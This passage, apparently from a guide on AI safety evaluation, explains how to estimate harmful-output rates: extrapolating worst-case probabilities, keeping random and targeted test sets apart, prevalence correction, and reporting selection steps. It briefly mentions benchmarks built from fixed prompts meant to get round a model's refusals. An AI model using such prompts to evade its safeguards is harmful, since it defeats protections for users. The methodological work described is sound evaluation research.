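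They also found that rewording a request could change the probability enormously. For Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million. The highest probability among 25 rewordings, none intended as an attack, was 19%. An accurate figure for one request therefore gives little idea of the risk from everyone who asks something similar. To estimate that risk, a company needs a sample of the ways people actually ask.

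### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used probabilities of this kind to forecast risks in deployments much larger than the test. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 10 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 100 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 1,000 will have a probability of 10⁻² and the riskiest of 10,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. Jones and colleagues fitted such a pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test set and extended it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to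 expect this pattern for many distributions.

For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, including sets of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. For a safety decision, it is better to forecast too high than too low.

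Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly. In a smaller test, they generated replies and checked them for a telling keyword. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

The extrapolation assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did in these experiments, because a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. A filtered test set breaks this assumption, and so do users who change their requests after a refusal. The largest simulated deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trials, and a random sample of conversations would suit their method.

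### A random part and a targeted part

No single test set can both estimate rates and cover severe or rare harms, so a company should build two. The first is a random sample with known selection probabilities, for estimating rates. Deployment simulation is one way to run it. The second is a targeted set of the harms, collected by any method that finds them, including pooled classifiers, experts' own prompts and past failures.

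The company should never average the random and targeted parts of the test set. Suppose the random part has 54 failures in 3,000 conversations (1.8%) and the targeted part has 400 in 2,000 (20%). Together they have 454 in 5,000, or 9.1%, which isn't the failure rate of any real group of conversations. Doubling the targeted part would raise the combined figure to 12.2% without any change in the model.

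The random and targeted parts also need different sizes and different rules for interpreting their results. To measure a rate of 1.8% to within half a percentage point, the random part needs about 2,700 conversations, whatever the size of the log. The targeted part needs enough prompts for each kind of harm. If the model passes all 300 prompts about overdoses, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1%. A rise in the random part's rate suggests that the model has become worse in ordinary use. A single severe failure in the targeted part may justify delaying a release, even if such requests are rare.

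A conversation from the log can belong to both parts if the company records how each item entered the test set. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) advises teams to mix production samples with difficult and hostile cases and to label each one as invented, sampled from production or derived from a failure. It also describes a common mixture of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard cases. An average over such a mixture needs reweighting before anyone treats it as a production rate. Commey does not claim that his own test suites of 30 cases each measure production rates. He designed them to catch faults after a change.

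### What current safety benchmarks cover

Most published safety benchmarks would fit in the targeted part. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as fixed prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody has foreseen.

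The 210 benchmarks also provide little information about how serious or common the failures are. Most (79%) rely mainly or only on pass or fail rates. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Only 34% list the risks they leave out, and 68% use single-turn exchanges.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often such requests occur in real use. Suppose a model fails on 2% of self-harm prompts. If one conversation in 1,000 on a companionship app involves self-harm, the implied rate is 20 failures per million conversations. On a coding assistant, where one conversation in 100,000 might involve self-harm, the implied rate is 0.2 per million.

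This is a useful correction for prevalence, but it assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts. That assumption does not always hold. GPT-5.4 passed all the Challenging Prompts on extremism but still failed in production. The implied rate is at best a rough order of magnitude, and a random sample is better wherever one is available.

### What to publish with the result

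Readers can judge a failure rate only if they know how the items got into the test set. The company should name the frame (for example, conversations stored in March) and state the selection criterion, including the version and threshold of any classifier. It should also give the number of items before and after each step. For the stratified sample described earlier, the record could look like this.

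| Step | Before | After | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in the log | about 1,110,000 | 1,000,000 | Unknown, and zero for chats with history switched off |
| Random draw, everyday | 800,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Random draw, medical and legal | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Human review | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

If reviewers can't decide about some replies, the company should report how many instead of dropping them, since dropping them is another filter.

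The record determines what the company can claim. Here it could write: "On conversations stored in March, our reviewers would reject an estimated 1.8% of the new model's replies (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 2.4%)." It could not replace "conversations stored in March" with "conversations", because about 110,000 conversations never reached the log. For the targeted part, it should report the failures for each kind of harm as a share of the prompts tested, and say that these shares are not failure rates in ordinary use.

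Publishing the results for each stratum also lets readers reweight them for other populations. Suppose the rate is 1% for medical questions and 5% for legal ones. A law firm whose staff would ask legal questions 90% of the time and medical questions 10% of the time could calculate its overall rate as 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%, or 4.6%. This is a fair forecast only if the firm's medical and legal questions resemble those in the log.
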